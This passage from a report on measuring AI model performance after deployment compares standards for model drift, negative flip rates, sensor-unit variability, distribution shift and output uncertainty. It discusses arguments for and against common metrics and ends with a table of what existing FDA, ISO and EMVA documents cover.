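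Such a plan shows that an update worked on the test set, but not whether it works for patients at home. The FDA raised that question in September 2025, when it requested public comment on measuring the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. It asked which metrics and data sources people use, how they detect a decline and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no new requirements, and the FDA evidently did not consider the methods settled.

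### Common methods and separate limits

The case for common standards is that many of these figures depend on how they are calculated. The negative flip rate depends on the choice of denominator, instability depends on the number of units tested, and the interpretation of a population stability index depends on the choice of cut-offs. A packer comparing two brands of scanner needs both makers to use the same formula and test design. Software companies would benefit too. An attendee at a NIST workshop said that differences in how teams calculate their metrics prevented the development of shared monitoring tools.

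The main objection is that how a system should be monitored depends on its use, which Rao and colleagues list as a separate barrier. A negative flip rate of 2.5 per cent may be tolerable in a system that detects bruised fruit but unacceptable in one that detects irregular heartbeats. Some systems are useful even if they work only for certain inputs, as long as users know which ones. Technology also changes quickly, and according to one paper in NIST's review, a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

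This objection is convincing for limits and for the frequency of checks, because both depend on the consequences of a mistake. It is much weaker for definitions and calculations. Camera makers can all measure the variation between pixels by EMVA's method, and each buyer can decide how much is acceptable for its purpose. Some parts of a test do have to differ between systems. Testing a language model requires repeated runs of the same prompt, while testing a scanner requires repeated scans of the same apple. A standard can allow for this by requiring a baseline of repeats and specifying what counts as a repeat for each type of system.

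Common measures carry a risk that workshop attendees raised as Goodhart's law: a statistic becomes less informative once people use it as a target. For example, a developer could avoid all negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, by re-releasing the old model. A standard for model updates should therefore also require reporting of the change in accuracy and the disagreement rate.

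The documents cover the five main measurements very unevenly.

| Measurement | What the documents contain | What the maker still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model drift | ISO/IEC TS 4213: terms and a method for comparing accuracy. FDA change control plans: criteria agreed for one device. | How to measure negative flips and disagreement, the baseline for retraining, all general limits |
| Variability between sensor units | EMVA 1288: terms and methods for cameras. CEN/TS 17660: methods and classes for air-quality sensors. | How many units and batches to test, and what to do for sensors that these documents do not cover |
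| Effect of the sensor on a model's outputs | ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft: methods for performance drops and paired inputs. ISO/PAS 8800: a process for road vehicles. | The number of units, the baseline of repeat recordings, the limit |
| Distribution shift | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2: a disputed term and guidance on testing. Article 72 of the AI Act: a duty to monitor. | The distance measure, the reference period, the window and the alarm threshold |
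| Uncertainty of the output | The GUM: terms and methods. ISO/IEC 17025: a duty for accredited laboratories. | Whether to state an uncertainty at all, and how to include retraining and sensor differences |
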